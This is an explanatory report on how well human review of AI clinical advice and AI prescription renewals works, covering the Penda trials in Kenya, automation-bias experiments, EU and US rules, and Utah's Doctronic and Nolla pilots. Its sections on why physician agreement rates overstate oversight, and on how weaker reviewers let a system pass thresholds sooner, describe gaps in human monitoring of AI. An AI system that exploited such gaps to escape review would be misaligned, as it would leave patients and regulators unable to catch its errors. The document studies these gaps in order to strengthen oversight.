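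Rewarding officers for clearing alerts is risky because they can also clear an alert by following bad advice. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Treatment errors were also common without a red alert. Physicians found them in 34% of visits where the tool's last colour for treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red.

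Officers also had reason to ignore advice that came late. During testing, Penda found that a warning sent when the patient left for the pharmacy came too late, because the officer had already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. Njeri told NPR that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Busy staff could still learn to dismiss advice that is correct but often unhelpful.

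Clinicians did not reliably reject harmful advice either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when officers had to click a button to get advice. The officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. Physicians judged the advice actively harmful in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. By comparison, the risks in an officer's original notes were fully removed in 118 cases. The audit had no group without AI, so it can't show in how many of the 67 cases the officer would have made the same mistake anyway.

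Penda's own team had reviewed 100 cases from the same version and found no harmful advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, as in the larger audit, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, which is a reason to have outsiders set the reference standard.

### Why fewer errors may not mean measurably less harm

Many patients in primary care have illnesses that get better without treatment. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold is a prescribing error, but the patient will usually be well within two weeks. Other errors cause harm too late for a 14-day trial to record. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, may cause a stroke years later.

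Patients' behaviour can also make worse prescribing look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may want an antibiotic and go elsewhere if they don't get one, so a clinic that stopped prescribing unnecessary antibiotics could seem to be failing more of its patients. In the same study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said in a follow-up call about a week later that they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 40% of patients answered the call.

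A third possibility is that care improved less than the notes suggested. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, received advice from a language model, and could then revise the plan. A physician examined and treated the same patient and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

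The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the advice helped them give better care in 95% of cases, but the treating physicians saw little difference. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38.3%, and the share with an incorrect or unnecessary medicine, about 21%, did not improve. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

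In the ratings of academic physicians who saw only the records of 59 of these patients, the advice reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. In the ratings of the physicians who had treated those patients, the reduction was 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients partly because their ratings had been unusual, so the exact figures don't apply to all 660. The academics may have been right, since they were more highly trained and gave more credit for better treatment of high blood pressure. But both Penda studies relied on physicians who read notes and never met the patient, and the Kano results suggest that this method can overstate an improvement.

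### How many patients a trial would need

Even if the 13% fall in treatment errors was real, it could have prevented only a few of the failures the trial counted. Suppose 2% of patients have a treatment failure, treatment errors cause all of them, and the errors AI prevents are as dangerous as the rest. The failure rate would then fall by 13%, from 2% to 1.74%, or 2.6 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If errors caused only half the failures, the fall would be 1.3 per 1,000. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, or 10 per 1,000.

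The number of patients needed grows very quickly as the expected difference shrinks. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate formula is:

*patients per arm = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² × design effect*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the failure rates without and with AI. The design effect, which the trial's planners set at 1.5, accounts for the tendency of patients of the same clinician to have similar results. The formula divides by the square of the difference between *p₁* and *p₂*, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

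| Outcome | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Patients needed in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, halved | 2% | 1% | About 6,900 |
| Treatment failure, reduced by a quarter | 2% | 1.5% | About 32,000 |
| Treatment failure, reduced by 13% | 2% | 1.74% | About 128,000 |
| Death or hospital admission, reduced by 13% | 0.37% | 0.32% | About 710,000 |

These totals don't allow for patients who drop out. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. That is close to the total in the third row, though he may have used different assumptions. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it.

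The trial's confidence interval for treatment failure ran from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients, which makes a large effect unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference does not establish equal safety. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went into hospital, so the trial could have missed a moderate increase or decrease in such events.

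The tool may still be most valuable in rare events. Penda's safety reports from the 2025 study describe a young adult with chest pain who died after seeing an officer without AI Consult. The model had produced several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but the officer could not see them. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen also died after red alerts, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. Penda's reviewers judged that heeding the alerts might have prevented both deaths. At 4 cents a patient, preventing even one such death in 100,000 visits would cost about $4,000 in model fees, but no feasible trial would be large enough to detect the difference.

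A trial in sicker patients would be more practical. If treatment failed for 10% of patients and AI reduced that by 13%, the same formula gives a trial size of about 24,000 patients. But the result would apply only to sicker patients, not to people who visit a clinic with a cold.

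## Laws and guidance that rely on a clinician's review

The European Union's AI Act, American guidance on decision support and American medical boards' policy all rely heavily on clinicians to review an AI system's output. None explicitly requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch, with or without the software. The performance evidence they call for is mostly about the software.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

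The AI Act sets detailed requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them "effectively". They must enable the person in charge of oversight to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
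- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system

A system could give a pharmacist all five abilities even if pharmacists using it missed half of the wrong doses. Article 26 separately requires deployers, such as hospitals, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this duty doesn't include a test of how many errors the overseers catch either.

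Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. No such rule applies to medical software, and requiring two people to check doesn't guarantee that they check independently. At the Sydney children's hospital, nurses did only 1% of the required double checks independently.

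In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that Article 14 appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. It requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible but not to reduce it, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will only add a warning to the instructions. Awareness may not be enough, since flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in the trial in Pakistan despite their AI training.

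Laux and Ruschemeier prefer a stricter reading of the law, under which a provider has to find out whether its measures work because Article 14 calls for effective oversight. A regulator who accepted this reading could ask for evidence about reviewers, although Article 14 does not specify what kind. The regulator might also need to question the hospital, which controls workload and staffing, because these also affect automation bias.

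The provider does have to document the system's expected accuracy. That figure is like the result from a study arm that tests the AI alone, and it doesn't measure how well a clinician performs with or without the system.

The AI Act also mentions the risk that reviewers rely too much on a system's output, but not the risk that they reject too much of it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate some human error as long as humans make the decisions. They warn that providers could respond by designing systems that encourage people to reject too much of the output. In prescribing, this could lead to more false corrections. It could also worsen a problem like the one at Penda's clinics, where officers neglected good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

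### Proving that automation bias caused an error

A lawyer would find it hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision is rarely enough to show bias, and that re-enacting the review as an experiment would probably cost too much.

The Australian students' results show how much the answer depends on a baseline. The students missed 77.8% of the planted errors with wrong alerts and 49.1% with no alerts. If wrong alerts never helped anyone catch an error, they caused about 37% of the misses (28.7 of the 77.8 percentage points), and the rest would have happened anyway. So without other evidence about a particular miss, automation bias is less likely than not to have caused it.

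It would be easier to prove that a wrong alert caused a false correction. Students withheld the designated safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios with wrong alerts and 7.4% of those with no alert, so by the same reasoning the alerts caused about 88% of the mistakes made with wrong alerts. These percentages come from students in a simulation and would be different for a working pharmacist, but a court would still need an error rate with wrong alerts and one without alerts to make the calculation.

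Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time a reviewer spent on each decision. A two-second approval suggests that nobody read the prescription. A longer review time is weaker evidence that the reviewer checked well enough to catch errors, since the students often missed them even after opening the right page of the drug reference.

### Which medical software Article 14 covers, and when

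An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product safety laws. These laws include the Medical Device Regulation, and the law firm DLA Piper states that most medical devices containing AI are high-risk. Prescribing software that counts as a medical device would therefore usually fall under Article 14. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, writes that purely ancillary AI features may now fall outside the high-risk category, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A feature that recommends doses would probably not count as ancillary.

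Article 14 does not apply to medical devices yet. It was due to apply from August 2027, but the Commission proposed changes to the timetable in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk requirements will now apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education.

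Article 14 may still stop applying to medical devices. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the Commission also proposed a reform of device law in December 2025 under which AI medical devices would no longer have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could adopt specific rules for them later. The 2026 amendments kept the devices under the Act. This disappointed the trade association MedTech Europe (2026), which had wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through device law instead of under two parallel sets of rules.

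The European Parliament's health committee took up the overlapping requirements again on 3 December 2026. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee supports removing them and wants the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. If the reform becomes law, hospitals' duties will depend on how the Commission and lawmakers write those rules.

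### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, some decision support software is not legally a medical device. Congress created this exclusion in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. The FDA issued this nonbinding guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January.

Software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

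1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional "to independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not "rely primarily" on them.

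The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include programs that warn about drug interactions and allergies. Such a program might compare a new prescription with the patient's other medicines and the drug's approved labelling. A pharmacist who doubts a warning can read the labelling and decide whether the warning applies.

The FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that recommends a single treatment, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. A clinician using it would be doing a primed check.

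The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining what the software is for, what information it uses and how they validated it. It also recommends that the software flag missing patient data for the user. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias.

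The FDA comes closest to requiring a test of reviewers where it writes in the guidance that, in some cases, developers "may need to perform usability testing" to see whether they have met the fourth criterion. It does not specify planted errors, a miss rate or a comparison with clinicians working without the software. A developer could show that users understand an explanation without learning how often those users notice a wrong recommendation.

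The fourth criterion concerns whether the software is intended to let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations, and clinicians may not do so. When the alerts were wrong, few of the Australian students looked up the dangerous medicine. Such a review also can't reveal an interaction the software failed to flag, because there is no recommendation to review.

The Chicago Tribune's test is particularly relevant because it involved the kind of warning the FDA uses as an example. About half the pharmacies sold the dangerous pairs without a warning, because alerts failed or pharmacists ignored them. The pharmacists' accounts of rushed work suggest that a clinician may have too little time for a proper review even when the patient's condition is not urgent.

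These weaknesses matter because excluded software does not need FDA review as a medical device, partly on the grounds that a clinician has the opportunity to check it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA made substantial changes in the January guidance without asking for public comment, and that its commissioner presented them as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation".

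There is still a good case for making simple interaction checkers easy to sell, because correct alerts reduced the students' miss rate from 49% to 8%, and costly regulation could keep useful alerts out of pharmacies. But this argument only supports software with a measured benefit, and the exclusion does not require developers to measure whether their software helps.

### The medical boards' policy on responsibility

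State medical boards license and discipline American physicians. Their national organisation, the Federation of State Medical Boards, set out a common approach to AI in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The federation considers the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm that results. Individual boards can issue their own policies, and the New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) uses some of the federation's wording.

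Under the federation's policy, a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the recommendation should record the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient comes to harm. Agreeing with the AI could therefore seem safer and less work than disagreeing, although the policy's effect on physicians is unknown.

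A recorded reason is also weak evidence of a good decision, as the students' reasons for overriding correct alerts showed.

The FSMB recommends that hospitals and others who choose AI tools give physicians reports on each tool's performance and regularly review how well it works. It does not recommend measuring how well physicians catch the tool's errors. A board that investigates individual complaints would learn little about this, because it would not see most of the errors that physicians caught or that nobody noticed.

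Making someone responsible may still improve their checking. Laux and Ruschemeier list accountability among the factors that affect automation bias. In the experiment on teams monitoring an automated system, people who expected feedback on their own work checked more carefully than those who didn't. But physicians can't get feedback on a missed error unless someone else finds it.

The policy is harder to apply if no physician reviews each decision. In May 2026, the FSMB (2026) announced a working group that will focus on AI tools with little or no direct physician supervision. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) asks the federation to push boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until their safety and legality have been reviewed further. Eleven organisations signed the letter in response to a pilot in Utah, where the state has waived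 parts of its prescribing law.

### Whether untested review legitimises unsafe tools

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that such policies can legitimise faulty algorithms, because agencies and vendors can point to the human check as a safeguard. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require evidence, including from experiments, that the proposed oversight works.

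Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic research institute ZEW, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it.

Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies well to the FDA's exclusion, which exempts software partly because a clinician can review its advice. The argument is less damaging to the AI Act, where human oversight is one of several requirements and is meant particularly for risks that remain after the others have been met. The medical boards' policy does not approve any tools, but it could leave a physician responsible for an error that the developer was better able to prevent.

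One reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. A harmed patient can ask a physician to explain the decision, and a medical board can discipline the physician but not the software. Clinicians also know things that are missing from the record, which may be why they caught most of the unsupported additions in the emergency discharge summaries.

Patients may also have a right to have a person responsible for decisions about their care. With some exceptions, EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. The FSMB describes informed consent as a conversation between physician and patient, which requires the physician to be able to explain the treatment without relying on the AI.

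These are good reasons to keep a clinician in charge, and they would still apply if the clinician caught few of the system's errors. So they can't show that an AI-drafted prescription is safe because a clinician has approved it.

Holding clinicians accountable fairly also requires knowing how often comparable physicians miss the same kind of error. If they miss half of these errors, a board that disciplines one physician for a single miss may be punishing bad luck, whereas a miss is more likely to reflect carelessness or a lack of skill if they miss only 5%.

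A single test written into law would not suit every system, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that fixed measures could overlook important differences in context. They propose that harmonised standards, the technical specifications that help companies comply with the AI Act, refer to current research on automation bias. A standard for prescribing software could also include a test of reviewers on planted errors, which providers would run with and without the system. Lawmakers would not have to amend Article 14 to add this test.

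## AI prescription pilots in Utah

Utah is running pilots to test whether AI systems can make routine prescribing decisions with less human review. At first, physicians must approve each prescription the system recommends before it goes to the pharmacy. Later they check prescriptions after they have gone to the pharmacy, and eventually they check only a sample. The decision to reduce review depends partly on how often physicians agree with the system.

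The first pilot uses software from Doctronic, a telehealth company, to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce announced it on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

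### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with the patient's record in Surescripts, a network that holds data on dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch.

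The exact terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement*, which the state and the company signed in October 2025 despite its title. It sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every AI decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every AI decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

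The state has since changed the rule for leaving the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. This is closer to the company's description in January, reported by Fortune (2026), that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category. The state also removed flecainide (which treats abnormal heart rhythms) and butalbital (a sedative in some headache medicines) from the list.

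The new rule is stricter, but 250 prescriptions is still a small sample for finding rare dangers. If physicians catch every dangerous renewal and find none in 250, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they catch only half, it could be as high as about 2.4%. A group of drugs could also reach 250 mostly through renewals of one common drug, so its rarer drugs could move to the second phase after very few checks.

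The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after the announcement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement's original term ended in October 2026, and the office has to decide on any extension.

In the second phase, a physician may object to a renewal after the patient has started taking the tablets. The pharmacist is then the last professional who can stop a wrong renewal before the patient takes it. Doctronic must label its renewals as AI-generated, and pharmacists can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician. The pharmacist's check may be weak, since about half of the pharmacies in the Chicago Tribune's test sold dangerous drug combinations without a warning.

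By the third phase, physicians' review can prevent only a small share of errors. If physicians catch half of the wrong renewals they see, they would catch 2.5% of all wrong renewals by reviewing a 5% sample, and 5% by reviewing a 10% sample. The sample is still useful for estimating how often the system errs, but the estimate will be too low if reviewers miss errors.

### The first five months of results

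In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The results come from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations.

| AI decision, per 100 requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
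|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | About 66 | About 6 |
| Escalate to a physician (28) | About 19 | About 9 |

The physicians agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases. TechTarget reports that when they disagreed with a renewal, they asked for more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that the renewal was appropriate. When they disagreed with an escalation, they considered it too cautious.

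Wrongly escalating a renewal is safer than wrongly approving one, because a physician still decides the case and the patient loses mainly time. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the system approved every case that physicians thought it should not have escalated, the share of renewals it approves would rise from 72% to about 81%. Physicians would no longer decide those additional cases, and the change would rely on the judgement of physicians whose own accuracy nobody has measured.

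The state also reports a higher agreement rate of 97%, which counts every renewal that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and must have sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them. This second review could therefore only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the undisputed renewals and questioned 6% of them, both physicians would have agreed with only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

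In slides for the Medical Licensing Board, the State of Utah reports that clinicians agree with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". This comparison is useful because even good physicians disagree about whether a patient needs another blood test. However, two physicians who have read the AI's recommendation may agree partly because both followed it.

Before the pilot, Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The main diagnosis matched in only 81%, so a plan could apparently count as matching even when the AI and the clinician disagreed on the diagnosis. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing a long-term medicine, so the 91% from the pilot is more relevant.

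About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in each case where its AI and physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". These ratings don't cover errors that the physicians also missed, because those cases count as agreement. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who deliberately tried to make the system fail found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users.

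### Why agreement is not accuracy

Physicians may agree with the AI because they have missed its error, and they may also object to a correct renewal. Let *e* be the share of the AI's recommended renewals that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong renewals that reviewers object to, and *f* the share of correct renewals that reviewers object to. Then:

*disagreement rate = (e × d) + (1 − e) × f*

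The pilot measured only the left-hand side, which was 9%. Many combinations of the three unknown quantities would produce it. The following figures are an illustration, not estimates of Doctronic's error rate:

| | AI errors (*e*) | Errors caught (*d*) | Wrongful objections (*f*) | Disagreement | Wrong renewals approved, per 100 recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless AI, fussy reviewers | 0% | – | 9% | 9% | 0 |
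| Flawed AI, perfect reviewers | 9% | 100% | 0% | 9% | 0 |
| Some of each | 5% | 50% | 6.8% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Poor AI, reviewers who miss half | 18% | 50% | 0% | 9% | 9 |

The cases differ even more once renewals go to the pharmacy before a physician has seen them. Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, pharmacies would receive 0 wrong ones in the first case, 9 in the second, 5 in the third and 18 in the fourth. A regulator who knew only the 91% agreement rate could not tell which of these to expect.

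The error rate for this task is probably below 18%, since a clinician has already chosen the drug and many of the patients are stable. It is more plausible that reviewers would catch only half of the errors. The unaided students in Australia and pharmacists in Singapore caught about that share, although they faced harder cases with planted errors.

The formula also counts every objection as either right or wrong, but the physicians' objections were requests for more information. A physician who asks for a kidney test before renewing a blood pressure drug may have stopped a dangerous renewal or only delayed a good one. The test result would help show which, so the state could learn more by following up on these requests than by asking a second physician whether the first was too careful.

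Even two careful physicians may miss the same error, because both depend on the information the AI collected. The 97% figure refers to whether a renewal was appropriate given that information. If a patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis and the AI's questions don't reveal it, the renewal can look appropriate to everyone who reads the file.

### The Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

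On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, had learned of the pilot only after it launched. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the signatories argued every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without this, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

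The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials wrote that physicians were reviewing every refill decision, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They gave no evidence of how many wrong renewals this review catches. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data, "specifically looking at AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics". Concordance rates measure how often the physicians agree with the AI, so the board would still not learn what share of wrong renewals the physicians miss.

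The state's stronger point was that the pilot is limited and reversible. It excludes controlled substances, Doctronic reports every month, and the office can change or cancel the agreement. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group on AI.

Doctronic's founders argue that the larger danger is patients going without their medicines. Matt Pavelle, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that not taking medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. That difficulty includes the cost of the drug, which easier renewals would not reduce. Oskowitz has said that the AI performs more checks than a typical physician visit and is "infinitely safer than ...", according to Becker's Hospital Review. More checks may well catch more interactions, but supporting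 his claim would require error rates for the AI and for physicians on the same renewals, which the company has not published.

Opinion outside Utah is divided too. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned at the launch that using AI without a physician's input poses serious risks. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, is more favourable and describes the safeguards, including physicians' review of the first 250 patients, as meaningful.

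### Comparing the pilot with ordinary renewals

Some critics wanted Doctronic to check each patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considers whether to require this. It acknowledges that the record can contain information Surescripts lacks, such as laboratory results, new diagnoses and notes that a doctor has stopped a drug.

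The office's main reply is that ordinary renewals often happen without this information too. In many primary care clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests, giving each limited attention. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they don't have. In most states, including Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill of many drugs based on the pharmacy's own records. Requiring a full record from Doctronic would therefore hold it to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

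This is a sound way to begin. A patient who can't use Doctronic might get a hurried approval from a clinician who doesn't know them, or run out of medicine, rather than see a careful physician with a complete record. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of them. Rejecting an AI system for making some errors would be unreasonable if the alternative leads to more.

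But the office compares the information available to each service, not their error rates. It concedes that precise national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals are limited. Without an error rate for ordinary renewals, its conclusion that any difference in safety "appears modest" is a guess. Suppose 2% of Doctronic's renewals are wrong after review. The pilot then makes patients safer if 5% of ordinary renewals are wrong, but doubles their risk of a wrong renewal if only 1% are. The memorandum's evidence about hurried clinicians and missing records is consistent with either rate.

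Similarly, neither the board's letter nor the memorandum gives the share of wrong renewals that physicians catch in practice. The letter describes what a physician should do at each renewal, and the memorandum describes what often happens instead.

The office acknowledges that its comparison is "not a complete defense" of Doctronic. It notes that an emergency physician can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them. It also accepts that a full record matters most in managing chronic disease, the kind of care the pilot's patients need.

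Its evidence about hurried renewals may also apply to Doctronic's physicians. If clinicians often approve queued refill requests after a brief look, these physicians might do the same with requests that an AI system has already recommended for approval. Yet the memorandum argues that requiring full records would add little safety, partly because the physicians review every renewal. They may be more careful because they know the pilot is closely watched, but in that case their results may not last. Their review before dispensing is also due to end with the first phase, while patients would continue to use the system without a full record.

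The office also relies on the list of permitted drugs, which it says excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Later in the same memorandum, it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and current laboratory results before any release of the anticoagulant apixaban. Both drugs were on the signed list. These precautions are sensible, but they weaken the argument that the list had already removed the drugs for which a full record matters most.

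The office recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would suggest, on a patient's first or second visit, retrieving their medical record or booking a free telehealth appointment. Patients could decline both, and Doctronic would record the reason. This would show why patients don't share their records, but not whether their renewals contain more errors. To check, the office could obtain the records of a random sample of patients, with their consent, after the AI had made its decision, and ask physicians whether the records would change the decision.

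### Acne prescriptions and the 95% threshold

In October 2026, Utah went beyond renewals and allowed Nolla Health's app to diagnose mild to moderate acne and write a first prescription for it. The app scores the severity of the acne from photographs of the patient's face at five angles, considers their medical history, and chooses among eight creams, gels and other skin treatments. It can't prescribe pills, and it must block or escalate certain patients, such as those who are under 18 or pregnant. The state calls these rules hard stops.

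The review again has three phases, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before these go to the pharmacy, the next 400 patients' prescriptions in weekly reviews afterwards, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. In the first phase, two physicians must approve every prescription. Before review can be reduced, physicians must agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and the AI must have missed no hard stops, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

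Doctronic's signed agreement lists physician agreement among its benchmarks but sets no required figure. Setting a figure in advance prevents the state and the company from deciding afterwards what counts as good enough. Legion Health's pilot, which renews psychiatric drugs, has higher thresholds than Nolla's. Its AI needs more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% would have missed all of these thresholds. Its 97%, which gives the AI the benefit of a second opinion, would have met only Nolla's.

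However, an AI system can pass an agreement threshold more easily when reviewers miss more of its errors. Suppose that 8% of a system's prescriptions are wrong and reviewers never object to a correct one. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors would disagree with 6.4% of the prescriptions, and the system would fail Nolla's threshold. Reviewers who catch only half would disagree with 4%, and the system would pass. The state could therefore relax its oversight sooner if the reviewers were less careful.

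Nolla's use of two physicians should help. If each independently caught half of the errors and an objection from either counted as disagreement, they would disagree with 6% of the prescriptions, and the same system would fail. In practice, the two would probably miss some of the same errors, especially if both had seen the AI's choice. The Medical Licensing Board also chose a physician to oversee Nolla's reviews, which gives the company less control over how strict the reviews are.

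An auditor could test the rule on hard stops by creating test patients who are pregnant or too young and checking whether the app blocks them, without relying on a reviewer to notice. Testing whether the app chooses the right cream is harder, because two dermatologists could reasonably prescribe different ones. An error in Nolla's pilot is less likely to cause serious harm than one in Doctronic's. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told the Los Angeles Times that the adverse reactions carry much lower risk than those of many other drugs, and the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. This is a good reason to try AI prescribing on acne first, but success there would not show that the same level of review is enough for anticoagulants.

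The state also approved a pilot by August AI, whose system will renew prescriptions for adults with stable long-term conditions. Like Doctronic's system, it checks requests against Surescripts and can't start a drug or change a dose. It also screens patients for suicidal thoughts. At first, clinicians will review refills before patients receive them. In later phases, they will review them only afterwards. The company needs the regulators' written approval before it reduces clinicians' oversight.

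### Physicians who have not seen the AI's answer

Doctronic's published results do not show how physicians would decide the same renewals without seeing the AI's recommendation. Doctronic could test this by giving the same request to two physicians in some cases. Both would see the patient's answers and dispensing history, but only one would see the AI's recommendation.

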